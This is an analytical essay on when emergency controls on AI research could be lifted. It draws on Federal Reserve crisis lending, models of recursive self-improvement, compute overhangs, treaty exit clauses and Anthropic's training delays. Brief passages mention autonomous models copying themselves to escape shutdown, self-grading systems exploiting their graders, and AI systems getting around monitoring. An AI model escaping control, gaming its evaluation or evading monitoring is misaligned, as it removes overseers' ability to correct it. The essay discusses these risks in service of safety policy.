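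The holdings of the Federal Reserve's Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF) followed the market. They reached $144 billion in the first week, peaked at about $350 billion in January 2009, more than a fifth of all commercial paper outstanding, and fell to around $10 billion by December. The facility closed to new business on 1 February 2010, along with three other crisis facilities. The Federal Reserve's *Monthly Report on Credit and Liquidity Programs and the Balance Sheet* (2010) attributed the closures to improved financial conditions. The other three facilities had a combined $172 billion outstanding a year earlier and nothing by the end of January 2010. The Federal Reserve lost no money on the CPFF and earned $849 million in fees alone, according to its *CPFF Transaction Data*.

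Officials still had to choose the closing date, which they had twice postponed, from April 2009 to October and then to February 2010. Falling demand made the choice easy, but closing still carried some risk because the issuers that stayed longest tended to be those that investors trusted least. As the facility's holdings shrank, asset-backed paper made up a growing share of them, and officials worried that some issuers might be unable to repay when the facility closed.

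### When emergency loans are too cheap

The Bank Term Funding Program did not charge banks a high rate for emergency loans. The Federal Reserve announced it on 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It offered banks loans of up to a year at 0.1 percentage points above the interest rate that markets expected over that year. It also valued the bonds that banks pledged as security at face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond with a market value of $85. Arseneau and colleagues calculate that borrowing from the programme was on average 0.62 percentage points cheaper than borrowing from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's permanent lending facility for banks.

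The generous terms made sense in March, when the aim was to convince depositors that banks could pay them. But they also meant that borrowing no longer tracked the danger. According to the Federal Reserve's *Funding Risks*, depositors withdrew a net $472 billion from the banking system in the first quarter of 2023, $99 billion in the second and $90 billion in the third, then put $260 billion back in the fourth. Meanwhile, the programme's loans grew from just over $60 billion at the end of March 2023 to a peak of $168 billion on 24 January 2024 (date from Banerjee and Villaluz, 2024).

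The late surge came mainly from a chance to profit, rather than from fear. Towards the end of 2023, markets began to expect interest rate cuts, which pulled the programme's rate below the rate the Federal Reserve pays banks on money they keep with it. In December, Bloomberg (2023) put the gap at 0.44 percentage points. A bank could borrow $1 billion at 4.96%, leave it in its account at the Federal Reserve at 5.40%, and earn about $4.4 million a year without risk. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg called the programme a "rate-arbitrage subsidy for healthy banks".

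The Federal Reserve (2024) ended this on 24 January by raising the rate on new loans to at least what it paid on reserves, and confirmed that new lending would stop on 11 March, as scheduled. Bloomberg reported that outstanding loans slipped to $165 billion within a week. They were still close to their record when the programme stopped lending, according to *BTFP shutters with loans at near-record high*, a report in the financial press. The programme therefore closed because it reached its scheduled end date, not because it lacked borrowers.

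Banks repaid the last loans by 7 March 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025) recorded about $9 billion in total income from the programme and no losses. Many banks repaid early, mostly as interest rates fell in late 2024. Those that kept their loans to the end tended to have larger unrealised losses on their bonds and more trouble borrowing elsewhere.

### Demand as a sign of danger

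The programme's loan records show that borrowing was a better sign of danger early in the panic than later. Arseneau and colleagues found that in the first weeks, banks borrowed with little regard to whether the loans were cheaper than the alternatives. Banks that first borrowed in the first three months also relied more on uninsured deposits than those that started later. Once the worst had passed, borrowing rose mainly on days when the loans were cheap. An official who watched only total borrowing in December 2023 would have thought the danger was growing.

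However, a high enough price on emergency loans partly serves as an exit criterion, because borrowers leave when the hazard recedes. Nobody has to measure fear or agree on how much of it is acceptable. Companies left the commercial paper facility because other lenders had become less afraid and offered them cheaper funding.

A limit on AI research would have no such feature. Emergency loans are an offer that banks can decline, which makes them a safeguard in the terms used here. A limit on research is more like a suspension of payments, a control that depositors want lifted whether or not the panic is over. Even during the suspension of 1907, the premium on cash was a usable signal of the panic, because the desire for cash was itself the hazard and faded as people calmed down.

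If a government capped the computing power that companies could use for automated AI research and let them trade their allowances, the price of an allowance would reflect how much companies valued doing more of that research. The price would probably rise as AI systems became better researchers, and it could stay high even after the research had become safe.

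## Whether AI capability persists and whether its acceleration can fade

The third step of the argument about AI is that capability persists and compounds. There is strong evidence that it persists, but whether it compounds, so that progress keeps getting faster, depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well. Progress could also slow almost to a stop without making any existing system less capable.

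### Why a capability stays

A trained AI model is a computer file made up mostly of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Weights do not wear out, and a copy works as well as the original. In *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett notes that the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte. They therefore fit on a portable hard drive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

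Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. Most of the expense therefore comes before the capability exists, and keeping it costs little. Unlike a virus, which must keep infecting new hosts to survive, a model can be stored on a disk for years.

Destroying every copy would not restore the earlier situation either, because developers would still know how to build the model and could probably do it more cheaply the second time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

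Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Even at the low end of this range, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today could be trained on about 1,200 of the same chips in four years. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, it could be trained on ten.

These projections depend on researchers finding further improvements, which a control on research would make less likely. They may also overstate what small groups gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others in which algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. At 1.5-fold a year, the model would still need about 20,000 chips after four years.

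### Released weights and deleted weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters after discovering a danger, or switch the model off, but it can do neither to a copy on someone else's machine. Once a developer has posted a model's weights publicly and thousands of people have downloaded them, nobody can recall them. If the developer shared the weights only with a small group, the authorities might stop them from spreading further but would struggle to confirm it. Barnett thinks it very likely that a dangerous model could run on clusters too small for governments to monitor.

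Unreleased models pose a milder version of the same problem. Developers train a model on many chips at once and save it repeatedly, so ordinary training leaves copies across a data centre. A thief could take one, and the developer could do so more easily. A state that deleted a model could not prove to its rivals that it had done so.

Barnett also considers models that could obtain computing power and copy themselves to new servers without human help. The paper cites a RAND report that examined extreme ways to stop such a system, including shutting down the global internet and setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett warns that even these might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding.

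The paper describes 15 developments that could cost governments the option of restraint and rates how easily each could be undone:

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued improvement in algorithms; new training methods and longer running times that raise capability; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of an autonomous model |
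| Difficult to reverse | Chips that governments cannot find; chip production that they cannot track; training spread over many small clusters; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The five developments in the top row are all information, either knowledge of how to build models or the models themselves. Hardware and politics appear only in the lower rows. The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and an organisation that wants a halt has reason to stress how little time is left. But the case for the top row's ratings rests mainly on how easily people can copy files and ideas, which doesn't depend on anyone's view of the danger.

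Because AI capability persists, it could even end a control by making it ineffective. Suppose a government bans training runs above a certain size. As algorithms improve, it has to keep lowering the limit and watching smaller clusters, until perhaps a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. The government might then give up the ban because it no longer worked, even though the hazard was greater than ever. Barnett sees no clear point of no return, since nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many or can tell, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do.

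### What could lower usable capability

Weights do nothing without chips and electricity, so the capability that people can actually use could fall even though the knowledge behind it survives.

Deleting a model's weights helps most if nobody has copied them and the government also controls the clusters large enough to train a replacement. The developers then lose the model for as long as that control lasts. If either condition fails, they have to repeat the training run at most.

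Removing chips would do more. Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, and a handful of factories make almost all the advanced chips. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they are off. A few hidden chips could still run a powerful model for a few users, but not thousands of copies doing AI research, which also needs computing power for experiments. Disconnecting the chips would therefore greatly reduce the hazard from automated research, but only until somebody reconnected them, just as an epidemic that fades because people have halved their contacts can return when they resume them.

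A loss of investment would affect the level of AI capability far less than the rate of progress. If an AI company failed, its creditors would presumably sell its chips and models to someone else. Services might close and prices might rise, but most of the capability would remain.

### A model of the rate

Economists often describe research with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

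g = k · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is software capability, measured as algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. The growth rate of A is g, the amount of research labour is L, and k is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much faster research goes with more labour. It is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find as A rises.

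If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as they use up the easier ideas. Companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips. When A grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that this rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of research labour. The ratio λ/β is usually called r, and economists can estimate it by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research.

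Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips do roughly twice as much research work, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the equation makes growth proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement adds research labour but makes the next improvement harder to find. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the added labour outweighs the added difficulty, and slows if r is below 1.

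The table shows A over ten doublings with β set to 1. In each case, A initially grows at a rate that would double it every six months.

| r | Speed of progress after ten doublings | Rise in capability | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | One eighth of the starting speed | 1,024-fold | About 17 years |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | 1,024-fold | 5 years |
| 1.3 | Eight times the starting speed | 1,024-fold | About 2 years |

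With r at 0.7, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.3), so by the time A has grown 1,024-fold, the rate has fallen to one eighth of its starting value. With r at 1.3, the exponent is +0.3, and the rate is eight times its starting value at the same point. Taken literally, the equation with r at 1.3 has A reaching infinity after about two years and five months, so something outside the equation would have to limit A before then.

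Capability ends up equally high in all three cases. If r is 0.7, a warning about speed could end by itself, because progress would slow until it fell below the threshold. A warning about the level of capability would still apply, and with more force, because A would be 1,024 times higher and still rising.

### What happens if computing power keeps growing

The slowdown in the table depends on the stock of chips staying fixed, but companies are adding chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. More chips can run more AI researchers, which partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

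If the AI workforce grows with both A and the number of chips, and r is below 1, A's growth rate eventually settles at r/(1 − r) times that of the chips. When humans did the research, it settled at r times the growth rate of the human workforce. If the chips now grow as fast as that workforce once did, automation multiplies A's long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − r), or about 3.3 for an r of 0.7.

Progress would then stop accelerating, but it would stay at more than three times its old speed for as long as companies kept adding chips at that rate. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so a warning tied to it might remain in force for years after the acceleration ended. The warning would lapse by itself only if the growth in chips also slowed.

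### Estimates of r

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from current data. They take algorithmic efficiency and research inputs, such as staff and experimental computing power, to be tripling each year. This gives an r of about 1, which is the boundary value.

The result depends heavily on both figures. Their own survey of the evidence includes estimates of 2.5-fold yearly efficiency growth for training at the largest scale and tenfold for everything that goes into a model. With research inputs still tripling each year, the first gives an r of about 0.8 and the second about 2.1. On this evidence, AI research could be well inside either regime.

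The simple equation also assumes that doubling A doubles research labour, and Cunningham and colleagues test that assumption separately. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration when each additional point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

One estimate of how close AI has come uses the 16 points by which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies at that time had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, equivalent in the equation to an r of roughly 0.6.

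They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the feedback would be even weaker. But an average over the whole period may understate what the newest models contribute. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain. If the index had risen by fewer than about seven points since staff reported the fourfold gain, the gain per point would have passed the threshold. Staff impressions cannot settle the matter, however, because they describe people's output rather than the pace of research.

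*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the autumn's evidence. It treats METR's assessment of Anthropic as substantial evidence that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is less than two years away. It adds that progress has been faster than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that already assumed very fast development. But METR estimated only the current speed, and a company could double its pace with r above or below 1, because the first large increase in AI labour speeds up research even if the gains don't lead to further acceleration.

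Earlier estimates do not resolve the question. Eth and Davidson examined the historical record of software progress in their 2025 study for the research group Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, better algorithms have not helped enough in finding further ones to sustain an acceleration without additional feedback. That feedback would have to come from AI doing the research, which has little historical precedent. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the debate rested on shakier data and assumptions than most people realised, and that experiments would help most. For example, a company could randomly vary the labour and computing power it gives research teams and compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive, and suggest asking managers how much faster their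 teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

### Bottlenecks

Even if r is above 1 today, it may not stay there. Research needs several inputs, and AI may multiply one of them until a shortage of another limits progress.

Computing power for experiments is the most discussed candidate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L in the growth equation with a combination of labour and research computing power. If the two are good substitutes, AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. If they are complements, a million AI researchers in a laboratory with no spare chips would have to wait to run their experiments.

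In a case between these extremes, where each 10% of extra labour raises research effort by about 3%, even an r of 1.3 has the effect of an r of about 0.4, and progress on fixed chips slows down. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how well one substitutes for the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

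A second limit is the difficulty of dividing up the work. Epoch AI, in a July 2026 report on parallel research, argues that effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to split up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use many AI agents at once. The report's author thinks such methods have usually improved fast enough that researchers and equipment were the scarcer input. Automation could reverse this. If a company gained a thousand times as many AI researchers in a year but learned to coordinate only twice as many, its effective workforce would double. This is a stricter limit than a low λ, under which each extra researcher still contributes something.

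AI also helps more with some parts of research than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a temporary "growth spurt". If training a model involves two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one, then even making that process free only halves the total cost. Some processes also have a natural limit. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, that usage can at most double.

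Under Amdahl's law, a general rule in computing, the parts of a process that have not become faster limit its overall speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, research would go at most ten times faster. Anthropic reports that its staff have run into this limit, because AI now writes code faster than people can review it. But such bottlenecks can move. The company now also has Claude check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

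Judging the results may be harder to automate than producing them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that the weak point throughout the field is the test that decides whether a change is an improvement. Self-training works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but degrades where a computer can't. Systems that grade their own work learn to exploit flaws in the grading. The survey covers only published research, though, and the most advanced work happens inside companies that publish little of it.

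### How an acceleration could start and stop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, brings these limits together in a single number that behaves much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle when R is above 1, and the effects die away when R is below 1. In the simple growth equation, with capability measured as the logarithm of A, χa equals λ and σ equals β, so R equals r.

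The difference is that Burtsev lets R change as AI improves. In his main example, χ rises because AI takes over more of the development process, while σ rises because researchers approach the limit of what current methods can achieve. R can therefore climb above 1 for a time and then fall back. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, at 50% of the way to the limit and superintelligence at 80%. He then varies only the strength of the feedback:

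| Feedback | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence | Where R falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 | Not applicable |
| Weak | 12.9 | 11.8 | About 30% of the way to the limit |
| Moderate | 8.4 | 2.7 | About 67% |
| Strong | 4.5 | 0.45 | About 87% |

Burtsev chose most of the values for illustration and took the 24-year baseline from expert surveys, so the years are not forecasts. But the example shows that an acceleration, like an epidemic, can be self-limiting, because research uses up the easy discoveries that sustain it. The acceleration ends well before AGI if feedback is weak, but if feedback is strong, it ends only after superintelligence has arrived, too late to be a useful reason for lifting controls.

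In every case, the system keeps the capability it gained while R was above 1. A scientific breakthrough can raise the limit and push R back above 1, much as a new variant can restart an epidemic. The next acceleration begins from a higher level of capability than the last.

Burtsev's results make it harder to decide when a warning should end. Extra money and staff can produce rapid progress while R is below 1, and when R first passes 1, the change may be too small to notice. Improvements also spread between companies. In one of his examples, every research group has an R below 1 on its own, but the groups exchange so many improvements that the whole network amplifies them. An official who assessed each company separately could conclude that the danger of acceleration had passed while the industry was still accelerating.

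### Evidence of natural slowdowns

Some sources of AI's recent speed look temporary. An early 2026 article, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. They could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips, but only while it used a small share of their computing power. METR's November 2026 update still found exponential growth in some capabilities, but the forecast period runs to the end of 2027.

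The same issue arises with OpenAI's statement in July 2026, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth shows how much the company values AI labour, but a share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less and can't keep growing this fast for long.

Anthropic's essay describes a scenario in which AI progress stalls. The exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. More data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case further progress would need a new idea. Chip production or electricity supply might also limit progress, or an outside shock might cut off either one. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so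 far stayed on the same curve. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. The company also benefits commercially if people believe progress will continue, although it presents the stall as the future that would give governments the most time to adapt.

Even in this scenario, Anthropic expects large changes from the AI that already exists. Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software within weeks of the start of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding such flaws. Defenders then had more trouble repairing flaws than finding them. If AI progress had stopped at that point, a warning about acceleration could soon have ended, but the flaws would still have needed repair, and anyone with a similar model could have searched for them too.

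### Whether a pause would destroy the momentum

A loss of investment could also slow AI progress, and a control might itself cause that loss. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on only two basic forces, Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and the rapid growth of investment, which depends on market sentiment. If a pause broke that momentum, investors might not return for a long time, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a period in which funding for AI research dries up. The author opposes a pause because they believe that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

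Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. That spending could fall if investors, like bank depositors, quickly change their expectations. Political opposition can also reduce spending without formal controls. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years.

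However, AI companies also earn money from customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Under a limit on AI research, companies could still sell existing models, and the restraint Barnett describes would let people keep using those that are not catastrophically dangerous. Share prices might fall sharply, since they assume further progress, but the companies would still have money to invest.

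Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last an extremely long time. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters say. This is a better reason not to fear a permanent halt than not to fear a long delay, because investors could remember AI and still wait ten years for proof that governments would not stop it again.

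How much momentum matters also depends on r. If r is below 1, steady progress requires a growing supply of chips and researchers, and a collapse in investment would slow it severely. If r is well above 1 even after allowing for bottlenecks, AI could keep speeding up its own development on companies' existing chips, with little new money. The momentum argument is therefore most convincing when r is below 1, but in that case acceleration would have faded anyway.

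If investment collapsed, AI progress would soon slow enough to meet an exit criterion based on speed. The government could lift its control and see little change at first, because investors would still be cautious. But the models, the methods and most of the chips would still exist, so when funding returned, research would resume from at least where it had stopped.

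## What waiting achieves and what it does not

Even if AI capability does not recede, a government could borrow one of two exit criteria from other emergencies. It could wait for a long enough period without incidents, as health officials do after an Ebola outbreak, or set an end date in advance, as the Federal Reserve did for its 2023 lending programme. Neither criterion requires measuring how dangerous AI is, so both are easy to apply, but either can end a control while the danger is still growing.

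### Calm under a control

Suppose a government bars companies from using new AI models to develop their successors, and five years pass without a serious incident. If every month carries the same chance p of an incident, independently of the others, the chance of 60 quiet months is (1 − p)^60. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the five years rule out, with 95% confidence, only monthly risks above about 4.9%. A risk just below that limit would still give about a 45% chance of at least one incident in the following year. The government would need almost 25 years in total without an incident to bring the limit down to 1% a month.

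These figures assume that somebody notices every incident. If half go undetected, the limit after five quiet years is nearly 10% a month.

The larger problem is that the limit applies only while the restrictions are in place. A town that closes its beach all summer will record no drownings there, however high the surf. The 42-day rule for Ebola avoids this problem because a broken chain of infection does not restart when life returns to normal. But lifting the control on AI would restart the activity the government thought dangerous, with models that nobody had tried in that role.

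Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI systems at least as powerful as today's to stay in use under an agreement to limit AI. Harmful incidents with those systems would be a reason not to relax the agreement, but an absence of harm would be only weak evidence that relaxing it was safe. Anyone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also cause incidents on purpose.

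The government would also have to decide what counts as an incident. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a public database, which recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. That is about 30 a month, so officials who counted them all could not expect one month without an incident, let alone 60. If they counted only catastrophes, they would have no incidents to record from the first day and would learn almost nothing from that.

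Relaxing the control in stages would be more informative, because each period without a disaster would be evidence about conditions closer to those the government intended to allow. But if disasters are rare, a period without one would still be weak evidence of safety at any stage. Officials would need to watch for something much more common, such as attempts by AI systems to get around their monitoring.

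### Chips and ideas that build up during a pause

The hazard can also grow while the control is in force. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under an agreement that caps the computing power used to train a model, because researchers would still find better algorithms and training data. Companies might also keep buying chips, even if the cap stopped them from using those chips together.

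As a rough illustration, suppose a government caps training runs at the size of today's largest, while algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. These rates are two of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The table shows each run's effective computing power, which is its actual computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with today's largest run set at 1.

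| Years under the cap | Largest run allowed | Largest run possible without the cap | Jump if the cap ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 2.5 | 8 | 3.3-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 68 | 11-fold |
| 3 | 16 | 560 | 36-fold |

In this example, a government that acted because it feared a run of size 1 would be permitting a run of size 68 two years later. Companies would also have reached 68 without the cap, so the pause has not raised the final level. But without the cap, they would have built a series of intermediate models on the way, and people would have had two years to learn from each one. With the cap, the last 11-fold increase could come in a single step.

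The table probably overstates the jump, because a cap would reduce demand for chips and researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. The government could also limit chip purchases, or raise the cap gradually, as Finke envisages.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists such "overhangs" among the ways restraint could do harm, because society would not have adapted to the accumulated progress. He also thinks algorithms are harder to restrain than chips because research is harder to monitor. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, still finds a strong case for giving governments the ability to slow AI down.

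### What existing treaties say about ending

In a study presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Finke examines when countries should relax an agreement to limit AI. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, that a few other states could still develop advanced AI, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Countries would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

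Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental treaties, counting the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its Montreal Protocol as one. None of them contains specific criteria for ending it entirely. They mostly set rules for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose:

- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships. After a minimum term, any party could end it for everyone with two years' notice, and Japan did.
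- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but either party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002 to build defences against attacks by terrorists and hostile states.
- North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 under a similar clause. Many other members do not recognise the withdrawal.
- New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that the parties could extend by up to five years. They extended it, Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. Both countries still have the weapons.

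Some treaties have good reason not to set conditions for their own end. The Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration because biological weapons will be dangerous for as long as people know how to make them, and a ban deprives its members of little that they want to keep. Governments have usually responded to such lasting hazards with permanent controls. A permanent limit on AI is harder to accept because it could forgo very large benefits. Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI therefore plan for an end, although some authors would never permit certain levels of capability.

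Finke grades seven types of condition on four qualities. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have been dealt with, even when companies or states try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom states keep to change course, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

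| Condition for relaxing the agreement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so that all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
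| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that scores high for accuracy. Finke thinks accuracy should count most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

The grades are one author's judgement. "Medium" seems high for the accuracy of an incident-free period, since Finke doubts that a lack of incidents under the restrictions is enough evidence of safety without them. The low grade for a time limit is easier to defend. Developers who are confident that an agreement will lapse can spend its last months preparing to train much larger models, and lobbyists know when to press for it to end.

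Finke nevertheless recommends a time limit, to postpone the harder choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke's proposal would instead start with binding limits and settle the conditions for lifting them later.

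A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke worries most that a country outside the agreement might start building a data centre large enough to catch up with the leaders. The fastest construction of such a centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began could resume training by the time the centre was finished.

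The plan sensibly allows for how little anyone knows now, but letting the limits lapse by default is risky. An extension requires agreement, so a state that wanted the limits to end could refuse both the proposed conditions and the extra two years. The limits would then lapse even though nobody had established that lifting them was safe. If they instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift them, a single cautious state could keep them forever.

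A fixed cap would also become less effective over five years. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, a run of the permitted size would be almost 100 times as productive by the end. Carlsmith warns that governments may be tempted to concentrate on halting AI first and work out how to approve further development later. If the halt doesn't fully stop progress, they may need an approval process sooner than they expect. That process is also harder to design than a halt, because an international body that judges whether a model is safe may have to see algorithms that countries want to keep secret.

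### A warning that never came down

A deadline does have one advantage, which the American system of terrorism alerts illustrates. In March 2002, the US government introduced a colour-coded scale with five levels, from green for low risk to red for severe risk, and set it at yellow, the middle level. Over the next nine years, officials sometimes raised the level to orange, and once to red for certain flights, but they never lowered it below yellow.

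The presidential directive that created the scale called for regular reviews. But officials could expect blame if they lowered the level and an attack followed, and they risked very little by leaving it alone. The colour hardly ever changed, so travellers learned almost nothing from it.

In April 2011, the Department of Homeland Security replaced the scale with alerts that expired on a set date unless the department extended them. In 2015 it added bulletins about general threats. These also expired, and the department often issued a new one to replace the old. But the bulletin from May 2023 expired that November, and the department did not publish another until June 2025.

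Terrorism had not ended in 2023, but by then officials had to decide to continue a warning, whereas under the colour scale they had to decide to end it. A deadline forces officials to choose again but gives them no new grounds for the choice. They may keep renewing the measure, as WHO has done with the polio emergency.

The harm a mistaken lapse would do also matters. People are slightly less alert if a terrorism bulletin expires a month too early, but a cap on AI training that expires a month too early lets companies start the large runs it was preventing, and nobody can be sure of recovering the models that result.

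### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic has adopted two time limits of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment.

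Anthropic will extend the delay beyond the January date if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The date therefore works like the expiry of a terrorism alert, except that the company deciding whether the model is safe to train also wants to train it.

The second limit is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. The restriction is purely a deadline, because it ends on a set day regardless of what anyone has learned about the model. Amodei describes it as an experiment and proposes a law that would require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency that could lengthen the wait substantially.

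The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has modelled how much time each of these would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
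| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimates for the waits are fairly generous because they assume that companies apply the waits throughout the acceleration. The estimate for the legal wait also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. All the medians come from wide ranges.

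*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so its results are not independent confirmation. It found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is small because researchers keep using the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the newest one.

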